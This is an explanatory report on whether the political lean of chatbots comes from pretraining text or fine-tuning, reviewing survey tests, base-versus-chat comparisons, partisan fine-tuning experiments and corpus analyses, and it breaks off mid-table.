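# Does fine-tuning or pretraining data cause political bias in language models?

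## What are the two explanations, and what would show which is right?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When researchers ask these models political questions, most of the models give answers that score left of center. A lean is a consistent tilt to the left or right on a stated test. Most studies find a lean, but researchers disagree about where it comes from.

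In pretraining, the first stage of training a chatbot, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning is all the training after that, which turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. Some researchers trace the political lean to fine-tuning, others to the pretraining text.

### How large the lean is in 2026

The size of the lean depends a good deal on how it is measured. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how the Washington Post asked six models a set of political questions in June 2026. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford designed the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The Post told each model to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, and a reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

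The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab promotes as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

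The Post's thirty-word limit leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic told the Post that the test does not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude generally has more space for context. One critic reran the questions on GPT-5.5 without the word limit and got left-only answers 62% of the time. Without any of the Post's instructions, the share fell to 34%. Some of the questions also paired an unusual position with a common one. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and a model that argued only against conquest was counted as left-leaning, although many conservatives would agree with it. When the critic removed both the instructions and questions like that one, the share fell to about 16%.

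Ordinary use also shows a smaller lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had three language models judge each of ChatGPT's replies in 1,019 real political conversations. In the 883 conversations where all three gave valid verdicts, the majority vote was neutral for 80.8% of replies, liberal for 12.8% and conservative for 6.5%, a net liberal lean of 6.3 percentage points. Those replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. All five newer models in the study showed a larger net lean on the same prompts, from 7.1 points for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3, so the low figure doesn't mean the lean has faded.

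The judges agreed only modestly, and the users may not be typical. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, warns that public collections of chatbot conversations are not probability samples of AI users. Zu found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations. Human judges do see a lean, though. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), GPT's default answers received an average approval score of 0.72 from people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from people on the conservative side, with large differences between issues.

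Studies disagree about Grok. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but left-only answers were still more common. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. These studies used different tests and often different versions of Grok, so they may all be right.

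### What enters at each training stage

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data. It lists 4.05 terabytes of broad, lightly filtered web documents, followed by 180 gigabytes of higher-quality text. The developer decides which collections to include and how to filter them, but the text was written by other people, almost none of whom were trying to teach a chatbot anything. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so its political bias is hard to test.

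Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, comes next. The developer collects example prompts, each with the answer the model should give, and trains the model to predict those answers. People write some of the answers and other language models write the rest. At this stage, the developer chooses the topics and sets the standard for a good reply. OLMo 3's SFT data totals 3 gigabytes.

Preference tuning comes next, using pairs of answers and a judgment of which is better. Some judgments come from other models and some from raters, people whom the developer pays to write or compare answers, usually under written instructions. Whether the raters' own politics affect the model is a separate question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model on these judgments to score answers, then trains the chat model to give answers that score highly. Direct preference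 optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo 3's DPO data takes up 810 megabytes, and its last round of training uses mainly mathematics and code.

The fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 is less than a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. That ratio is a poor measure of influence, because fine-tuning works directly on the answers users see. System prompts, the standing instructions that companies attach to each conversation, can also shift a chatbot's politics without any training. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's public stance. The Decoder infers that someone intervened deliberately on that topic, but the answer alone is not enough to tell whether they used training or a system prompt.

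### Why two tests of the same model can disagree

A forced-choice test makes the model pick from a fixed set of answers. The Political Compass Test, which researchers have used widely on language models, has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The model must strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree, with no neutral option. An open-ended test lets the model write freely, and a person or another model then judges the text.

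*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats on the same 62 propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of them when it had to choose an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote an opinion piece or something similar. Mistral 7B, a small open model, did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself produced some of the agreement. The format also affected the political score, since about two-thirds of the reversals on economic questions moved the answer from left to right.

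Another reason for the mismatch is that the four options don't allow a balanced answer. When the researchers showed the options without requiring a choice, two versions of GPT-4 never picked one. Across ten models, 63% of a sample of responses that didn't pick an option gave arguments for both sides. A forced-choice test therefore measures which side a model picks when it has to choose, while the answers to an open-ended test are closer to what a user would read. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* argues for realistic, open-ended testing on similar grounds.

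Forced choice still has some value. Small wording changes moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral a long way across the compass, but both stayed in its left-libertarian quadrant. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across many different questionnaires. A model's lean therefore seems more consistent in direction than in size. This matters in the search for causes because base models cannot hold a conversation, so researchers who compare training stages often fall back on forced choice.

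### The explanations in their holders' terms

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the partisan pattern is "introduced or substantially amplified by the alignment step" (that is, fine-tuning), rather than being mainly a product of pretraining data. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach a similar conclusion about favoritism toward particular countries. They argue that fine-tuning creates these preferences and that models do not simply inherit them from the internet, but they concede that base models may carry latent biases that their forced-choice test fails to draw out.

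Ceron and colleagues argue that the bias comes from pretraining data. They find more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training set they examined, and a strong correlation between the positions in the text and the positions the models take. Most base models show that correlation before any fine-tuning. The persistent lean of "anti-woke" chatbots seems to fit this explanation, since companies that want a different result still train on much the same web text. The Decoder suggests this explanation for Grok, but adds that Grok's developer may have trained it on other chatbots' outputs. If so, Grok could have picked up the effects of those chatbots' fine-tuning.

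A third explanation is that pretraining gives a model a political lean, which fine-tuning then reveals or amplifies. This relies on a distinction between latent bias in the pretrained model and observed bias in its answers, which Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) draw in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. Some support comes from a study of non-political choices, *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked OLMo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and tested it after each stage of training. They called a repeated answer deep if the model kept giving it when they put the question in other everyday settings, and shallow if it did not. Deep biases affected 9.8% of the questions in the base model and 12.6% at the end of training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Pretraining had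 therefore set most of the durable preferences, while fine-tuning added many that depended on the wording. Political answers may not follow the same pattern.

Which explanation is right matters legally in the United States. Under President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), agencies may buy only models whose developers do not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A political lean that comes from a company's fine-tuning choices looks far more like intentional encoding than one the model picked up from web data in pretraining. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may ask vendors about both stages.

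### What would settle it

Much of the dispute mixes three questions. One is when in training a political lean first appears. Researchers can answer this by testing the same model after each stage, but a lean that first appears after fine-tuning may already have been latent in the base model.

Another question is which training stage can change a model's political lean. Researchers can test this by intervening, for instance by fine-tuning a model on partisan text and testing it again. If its lean shifts, that proves fine-tuning can change a model's politics, but not that it did so in any product on the market.

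The hardest question is which training stage produced the political lean in a particular chatbot, such as GPT-5.5. Answering it requires knowing what GPT-5.5 would have been like if OpenAI had trained it differently, and neither a before-and-after test nor a demonstration on another model can show that alone.

In the ideal experiment, a developer would pretrain the same model twice, once on a corpus with the web's usual political skew and once on a balanced one, and then fine-tune each base model on two different sets of data, giving four chatbots. Their political lean would depend only on the fine-tuning data if fine-tuning alone caused it, and only on the corpus if pretraining alone did.

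The result could easily fit neither explanation neatly. In the invented example below, higher numbers mean a stronger left lean. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example compares one ordinary fine-tuning set with no fine-tuning.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed corpus | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced corpus | 0 | 0 |

The finished chatbot in the top row has a lean of 6. Removing the skew from its corpus lowers the lean to 0, a drop of 6 points, and removing the fine-tuning lowers it to 2, a drop of 4. The two drops add up to 10, more than the whole lean, because 4 of the points appear only when both causes are present and so are counted twice. In this example fine-tuning triples the existing lean, so it adds nothing when the corpus has no skew. The 6 points therefore can't be divided into a separate share for each stage.

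Suppose instead that the balanced corpus still gave 0 before fine-tuning but 4 after. Removing the corpus skew would then take away 2 points and removing the fine-tuning would take away 4, which add up to the full 6. A researcher who tested only the ordinary chatbot would find a lean of 2 before fine-tuning and 6 after in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the researcher would need to measure the lean of a model with a balanced corpus and ordinary fine-tuning.

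Itzhak and colleagues call pretraining one model on different corpora "costly and unrealistic", and they ran a cheaper version of the design. They fine-tuned two existing pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. This is good evidence that pretraining can have effects that persist through fine-tuning. But the biases were not political, and the experiment swapped SFT-style data, not preference judgments. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data, so the result cannot isolate the effect of the corpus.

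## Do models move left when they are fine-tuned?

Chat models score further left than base models on most tests. Several research groups have found this using different questions and models, and it is the main evidence that fine-tuning causes left-leaning bias. The base models' scores are the weak point in this evidence, because incoherent answers can average out to a score that looks neutral.

### Survey answers from base and fine-tuned models

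*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. Four were base models, and the developers had fine-tuned the other five with human feedback. For each question, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to give each answer, then compared those probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as liberals, conservatives and people over 65.

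Their alignment score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's answers match the group's exactly. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. The researchers divide this distance by the largest one possible, subtract the result from 1 and average over all the questions. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" to a question with a four-point scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always gives the second answer is one step away of a possible three, so it scores 0.67 on that question. A model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

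The table pairs three of the base models with fine-tuned models from the same developer. The pairs are approximate because the developers' public descriptions of these models were incomplete.

| Model | Type | Score with conservatives | Score with liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | Base | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Fine-tuned | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
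| ada (OpenAI) | Base | 0.810 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | Fine-tuned | 0.707 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Base | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Fine-tuned | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

OpenAI's davinci was almost equally close to liberals and conservatives. The fine-tuned model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.090 lower with conservatives and 0.053 lower with liberals, so it was further from both groups, especially conservatives. The resulting gap of 0.038 is small, about a tenth of one step on a question with four options.

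The other pairs fit this pattern less well. AI21's fine-tuned model moved slightly toward liberals, but Santurkar and colleagues judged that it still behaved much like a base model. OpenAI's small text-ada-001 scored about 0.10 lower than ada with both liberals and conservatives, and stayed slightly closer to conservatives. Fine-tuning evidently moves some models left more than others, and it may not move some of them left at all.

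Part of the drop for text-davinci-003 occurs because it put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer to most questions, whereas people in any political group disagree among themselves. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. When the researchers compared its answers with each group's most common answer instead of the group's full distribution of answers, they were close to those of liberals and moderates.

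A hypothetical example shows how this collapse onto single answers could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives answer yes to a question. A model that answers yes 52% of the time scores 0.92 for similarity to liberals and 0.88 for similarity to conservatives. If fine-tuning makes the model answer yes every time, its scores fall to 0.60 and 0.40. The gap between them grows from 0.04 to 0.20, even though yes was already the model's more common answer. Fine-tuning could therefore increase a measured lean just by making the model give its most common answer more often.

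The lean also varied by topic. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were generally liberal but sided with conservatives on religion, so fine-tuning had not moved every answer to the left. Santurkar and colleagues cite earlier work by Perez and colleagues (2022), who tested models on questions written by other language models. There too, models trained with human feedback often took positions associated with the left, for instance on gun rights.

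### The same model before and after

Later studies compared more closely matched models. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 responses from 11 models to 89 political statements. They worded each statement in three ways, one of which reversed its political position, and tried ten ways of introducing it. The models mostly answered in free text, and a classifier marked whether each answer agreed with the statement. In all three families of open models, Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the chat versions scored further left than the base versions, which all scored close to zero. No model was clearly on the right.

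In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had models vote 100 times each in a simulated election between Biden and Donald Trump. The chat versions of Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8×7B and Qwen1.5-72B chose Biden every time. The base versions chose him 85, 47 and 100 times, respectively. All 15 of the Llama base model's votes for Trump came when his name was listed first, so they may reflect the order of the names rather than a preference.

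The researchers also asked the models about the candidates' policies on 45 topics and scored how positive the answers sounded. On neutral questions, answers about Biden scored higher than those about Trump by 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for the chat versions. On questions about the policies' negative effects, the gap was 0.012 for the base models and 0.117 for the chat versions. The fine-tuned chat versions showed a stronger preference for Biden, but on the neutral questions, about two-thirds of their gap was already present in the base models.

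Recent papers sometimes omit that detail. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) calls RLHF and DPO the "leading candidate" for why different models converge politically, and cites both Faulborn and Potter for the view that base models start near the center. Potter's results don't support this view well, since two of the three base models voted overwhelmingly for Biden. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) more carefully describes base models as "often" relatively neutral, based on Faulborn's evidence.

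### Neutral or unreadable?

In the best-known comparison, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models, repeating each test ten times. The chat models scored left of center on most tests. On the Political Compass Test, they averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis, where negative scores mean left-wing and libertarian, respectively. The base models scored close to the center, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from random answers.

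This suggests that the lean comes from fine-tuning, though Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% of the chat models', and many of the base models' valid responses were hard to interpret. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each response to one of the test's options, then checked a sample by hand. In the sample, his choices agreed with GPT-3.5's for 93% of the chat models' responses but only 56% of the base models'. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.91 for the chat models and 0.41 for the base models.

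A model can score near the center because it is neutral or because its answers are mostly random. If a model's coherent answers would average −4 but half of its answers are random, its overall score will be about −2, so that much noise shrinks a lean without hiding it completely. Rozado's base models scored so close to random that their lean could be weak or their answers could be mostly random, and the tests can't show which. Rozado notes that a model can also score near the center by taking strong positions on both sides that cancel out, and thinks the base models did this.

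Faulborn and colleagues face the same difficulty. On their measure, a model that agrees with every statement scores zero, because its agreement with the left-wing statements cancels its agreement with the right-wing ones. This makes sense for a chat model, since a model that endorses both sides has no consistent lean, but a base model that agrees with any statement it is given would also score zero. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's introductory wording. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". The chat versions were generally more stable, so the findings about chat models' political lean are much firmer than the findings about their lean before fine-tuning.

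Some researchers avoid the problem by starting their comparisons after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) always begin with SFT because it teaches the model to give an option number where the test expects one. This makes the later stages easier to compare but leaves no usable measurement from before fine-tuning.

A better approach is to let base models write freely. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) tested six base models and 20 chat models in four ways. He compared their vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had another model classify their policy recommendations, and measured how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. On these three measures, the base models leaned mildly left and the chat models leaned further left. On the fourth measure, three political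 quizzes, the base models again scored near the center, even though he gave them a long prompt with sample questions and answers to show them how to respond.

These results make it unlikely that the base models were neutral, although the vocabulary measure has a flaw. Rozado points out that phrases Democrats favor, such as "health insurance", may just be more common in everyday English. He offers two explanations for the larger lean in chat models. Fine-tuning may amplify an existing bias, or it may be neutral and only make the model coherent enough for the bias to show. If the second explanation is right, the lean comes from pretraining, even though every chat model in the study scored further left than every base model.

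### Fine-tuning on partisan and ordinary data

Fine-tuning can change a model's politics. Rozado (2024) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, already a chat model, one on left-leaning material and the other on right-leaning material. The left-leaning data came from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, books by left-leaning writers, and left-leaning answers generated by GPT-3.5. It totaled 7.6 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The right-leaning data totaled 6.8 million tokens and came from equivalent sources, including *National Review*. Each version moved in the intended direction on the political tests.

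Preference tuning can also shift a model's politics. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) started with posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning communities on Reddit. They used a large Llama model to select posts and turn them into pairs of opposing answers. DPO on 2,800 right-leaning pairs moved Llama3-8B to the right, and 2,300 left-leaning pairs moved it to the left. Mistral-7B also moved right. The training changed only a small fraction of each model's parameters and ran on a single GPU.

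Agiza and colleagues also found that raw partisan text shifted models less than instructions paired with partisan answers. Such pairs train the model directly on how to answer, which helps explain how a small fine-tuning set can have a large effect. The study's evidence on how far the models moved is weaker, because one of its two measures was GPT-4's rating of answers to five prompts, two of which were identical.

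In both experiments, though, the researchers chose partisan data on purpose, which commercial developers may never do.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary practice by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular datasets not designed to be partisan. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers. They tested the models repeatedly during training on 550 open-ended questions and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

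The two datasets had different effects on the smaller Llama model's answers about immigration. WildChat raised the neutral share by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but raised support for immigration by 15. Ordinary SFT can therefore shift political answers quickly, and the direction depends on the data.

That counts against the argument in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) that the goals of alignment training themselves make a left lean unavoidable. The content of the data may matter more than those goals. Ceron and colleagues found that in the most political fine-tuning set they examined, 2.27% of documents leaned left and 0.36% leaned right.

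Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference tuning changes little after SFT, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually take similar political positions. But in their own results on climate change, DPO barely changed the share of supportive answers, while PPO, the reinforcement learning method often used in RLHF, raised it by 20 points, and SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised it by 27 points. Preference tuning on ordinary data may therefore also contribute to a lean, depending on the method.

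### New comparisons from 2026

Two 2026 studies compared base and chat models directly and reached very different results. Bladon and Bent studied favoritism toward countries rather than a left or right lean. They gave seven pairs of models short accounts of international incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably and swapped the order of the countries, to filter out models that merely preferred a certain word or position.

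Six of the seven models shifted toward their developer's home region after fine-tuning. All three Western models became less favorable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favorable. The fourth, Yi, moved slightly against China. The clearest case was Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its base version favored China and other countries almost equally, while its chat version favored China by odds of about 18 to 1.

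The evidence for a general pattern is weaker than the evidence for Qwen. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move the same way one time in eight. The base version of GLM, another Chinese model, was also so unlike the other base models that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on some fine-tuning data.

This study deals with part of the readability problem. All the base models except Mistral's put at least 99% of their probability on one of the two permitted answers, so invalid responses can't explain their near-neutral scores. But the study doesn't rule out latent bias. Qwen's pretraining text, which was mostly Chinese according to Bladon and Bent, could have given it a preference for China that only fine-tuning brought out. The researchers also can't tell whether SFT, preference tuning or some other step caused the shift.

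In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Wendy Tam found that fine-tuning made a model's answers more balanced. Tam gave the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science. The base version often completed them in a partisan voice, sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The chat version called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and gave arguments for and against. It described Medicare for All as a proposal for universal coverage.

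Tam also compared the two versions' internal activity, using a probe she had trained in earlier work to distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. The scores spanned a range of 1.75 for the base version and 0.40 for the chat version. Because she had trained the probe on the chat version, the base version's scores don't reliably indicate left or right. The comparison shows that fine-tuning narrowed the range of scores on this one probe, but the completions are better evidence that it reduced partisanship.

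Those completions also show how a base model could score near the center on a quiz without being neutral. It continues in whatever voice the opening words suggest, and the political leanings of those voices may cancel out across many questions. Fine-tuning replaces them with the more consistent voice of an assistant, which was balanced in Tam's experiment.

Forced-choice tests may explain some of the left lean in other studies, as Tam suggests, but not all of it. Chat models also leaned left in the open-ended tests by Potter and colleagues and by Rozado, whose sample included the chat version of Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Tam's model. The results may have differed because of the prompts. Tam used unfinished sentences that could naturally be completed with an overview of a subject, while Rozado asked how the United States could improve its policies. A model can describe both sides of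 a debate fairly and still favor left-leaning policies when a user asks for recommendations. Tam tested only one model, so her result doesn't show how common this balanced style is.

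## Does the pretraining data lean left, and do models inherit it?

The argument for pretraining as the cause is that nearly all chatbots start from huge amounts of similar web text, even though each company fine-tunes its models in its own way. If that text leans left, models from rival companies could all pick up the same lean before any fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues found a left lean in all four pretraining corpora they checked, but it is much harder to establish whether chatbots got their own lean from such text.

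### Training models on partisan text

The most direct test is to change the training text and see whether the model's political views change. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, first gave the Political Compass Test to 14 language models, most of them without any chat training. The test scores economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and social views from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). The models' scores fell in all four quadrants, so pretraining on ordinary text doesn't always produce a left-leaning model.

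BERT and related early models were more socially conservative than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT learned partly from books, while later models learned mostly from web text, which tends to be more liberal. They add that RLHF may also have contributed, since developers adopted human feedback for GPT-3 and later models.

The researchers then continued the pretraining of two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of about the same size. News outlets and Reddit each supplied a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so the researchers showed it each proposition followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote short responses, which another model classified.

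Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points with Reddit text and 0.64 with news text. Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an extreme model by using more partisan text and by repeating it more often, but with either method, RoBERTa's economic score stayed near the center and its social score stayed well short of both ends of the scale.

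Because the researchers controlled the text, these results show that text can cause a shift, but not that ordinary web text gave today's chatbots their lean. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the partisan text came in concentrated form at the end of their training. A web corpus mixes left and right and is mostly not political.

Feng and colleagues also tested the question more directly by fine-tuning four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. Only the earlier text differed, so any political difference between the versions must have survived the fine-tuning. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech aimed at Black people, while the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech aimed at white people, the right-leaning version did better, scoring 86.9 to the other's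 86.2. These differences are small, and detecting hate speech is very different from giving an opinion on taxes. Still, the study varied the earlier text while holding the fine-tuning fixed, which is half of the ideal two-by-two experiment.

### The political content of the training data

Ceron and colleagues sampled up to 500,000 documents from each of six training sets for three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia), leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties. "Neutral" covers documents with no political content as well as those with no clear side.

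| Training set | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3 pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3 later pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2 pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 SFT data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 DPO data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

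The classifier's labels contain errors. On 2,923 news articles labeled by people, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. It did better on a small set of documents from OLMo's corpus, finding 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Since it missed left-leaning text more often, the true leftward skew may be larger than the table shows.

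False positives could matter more. The classifier marked 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it marked only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But since about 94% of documents are neutral, even a low rate of false positives could make up a good part of the documents it marked as political. Ceron and colleagues also ran a rougher check without the classifier, by counting articles from news outlets with a known political leaning. In the three corpora where this was possible, left-leaning outlets again supplied more of the text than right-leaning ones.

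These figures can be used to argue that either pretraining or fine-tuning causes the bias. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents are political, compared with 2.46% of the fine-tuning documents. OLMo 3's pretraining data is also so much larger than its fine-tuning data that nearly all the left-leaning text in its training comes from pretraining. But 86% of the political documents in the fine-tuning data lean left, compared with about 64% of those in Dolma 3, the pretraining data.

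The difference between the stages looks smaller if we subtract the right-leaning share of all documents from the left-leaning share instead of taking their ratio. The left-leaning share is 1.67 percentage points higher in Dolma 3 and 1.91 points higher in the SFT data. The SFT gap is only slightly larger because less of that data is political. It's unclear which measure better predicts a model's lean.

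The figure for DPO data is especially hard to interpret. A left-leaning example pushes the model left only if the preferred answer is further left than the rejected one, and a count of left-leaning documents doesn't show which answer is further left.

Fine-tuning data may also get its own skew from pretraining, because language models write many of its answers. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in WildChat, one of the datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used. If GPT-3.5 learned a political lean from web text, a model fine-tuned on WildChat could inherit some of it.

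### What the correlations can and can't show

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the text with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as social welfare, migration and environmental protection. To score the text, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then divided by the sum of the two. If 80 documents support a policy and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.6. To test the models, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, asking about each statement in 72 ways and sampling 30 answers each time.

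The base version of OLMo 3 correlated with its two pretraining sets at 0.92 and 0.91. After SFT, the model correlated with the SFT data at 0.96. Falcon 2 correlated with its corpus at 0.88. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because so many of its answers were invalid. Invalid answers also make Rozado's near-center scores for base models harder to interpret.

These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. The 95% interval for 0.91 runs from 0.59 to 0.98, and the interval for 0.96 runs from 0.80 to 0.99. The intervals overlap so much that the apparent rise after SFT may be due to chance.

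A correlation also ignores how strong a lean is. Suppose a corpus scores 0.6 on four left-wing policies and −0.6 on four right-wing ones. A model that scores 0.1 and −0.1 on those policies correlates perfectly with the corpus, and so does a model that scores 1 and −1. The correlation therefore can't show whether fine-tuning made a lean several times stronger. A match can also arise easily, because almost any left-leaning model will correlate with almost any left-leaning text when some policies are left-wing and others are right-wing.

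The four pretraining corpora are also very alike, correlating with one another at 0.96 on average, even though Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training data doesn't overlap. If OLMo's base model correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and another corpus correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.96, then the model must correlate with that other corpus at 0.77 or more, even if that corpus wasn't in its training data. So a high correlation between a model and a corpus is weak evidence that the model got its views from that corpus.

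Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "associative rather than causal". Their best evidence for the influence of pretraining may be that OLMo's base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, although its lean on two of the eight issues was too weak to distinguish from zero. Their results also offer some support for the influence of fine-tuning, because the supervised fine-tuning data leaned significantly more strongly than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues.

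### How well models predict each party's words

Base models answer questions badly, but pretraining teaches them to predict text. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) therefore compared five base models with their chat versions by measuring perplexity instead of asking questions. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. If a model gives a text of L tokens the probability P, its perplexity is P^(−1/L). For example, a model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 25 would have a perplexity of 25.

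One of their three datasets contains speeches from the European Parliament in 21 languages. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B by political group, ordered roughly from left to right, with non-attached members last.

| Group | Base model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | 27.7 | 32.8 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 30.1 | 36.0 |
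| Liberals and Democrats | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| European People's Party (center-right) | 25.1 | 29.8 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 30.2 | 35.9 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 25.4 | 30.1 |
| Non-attached members | 30.8 | 36.9 |

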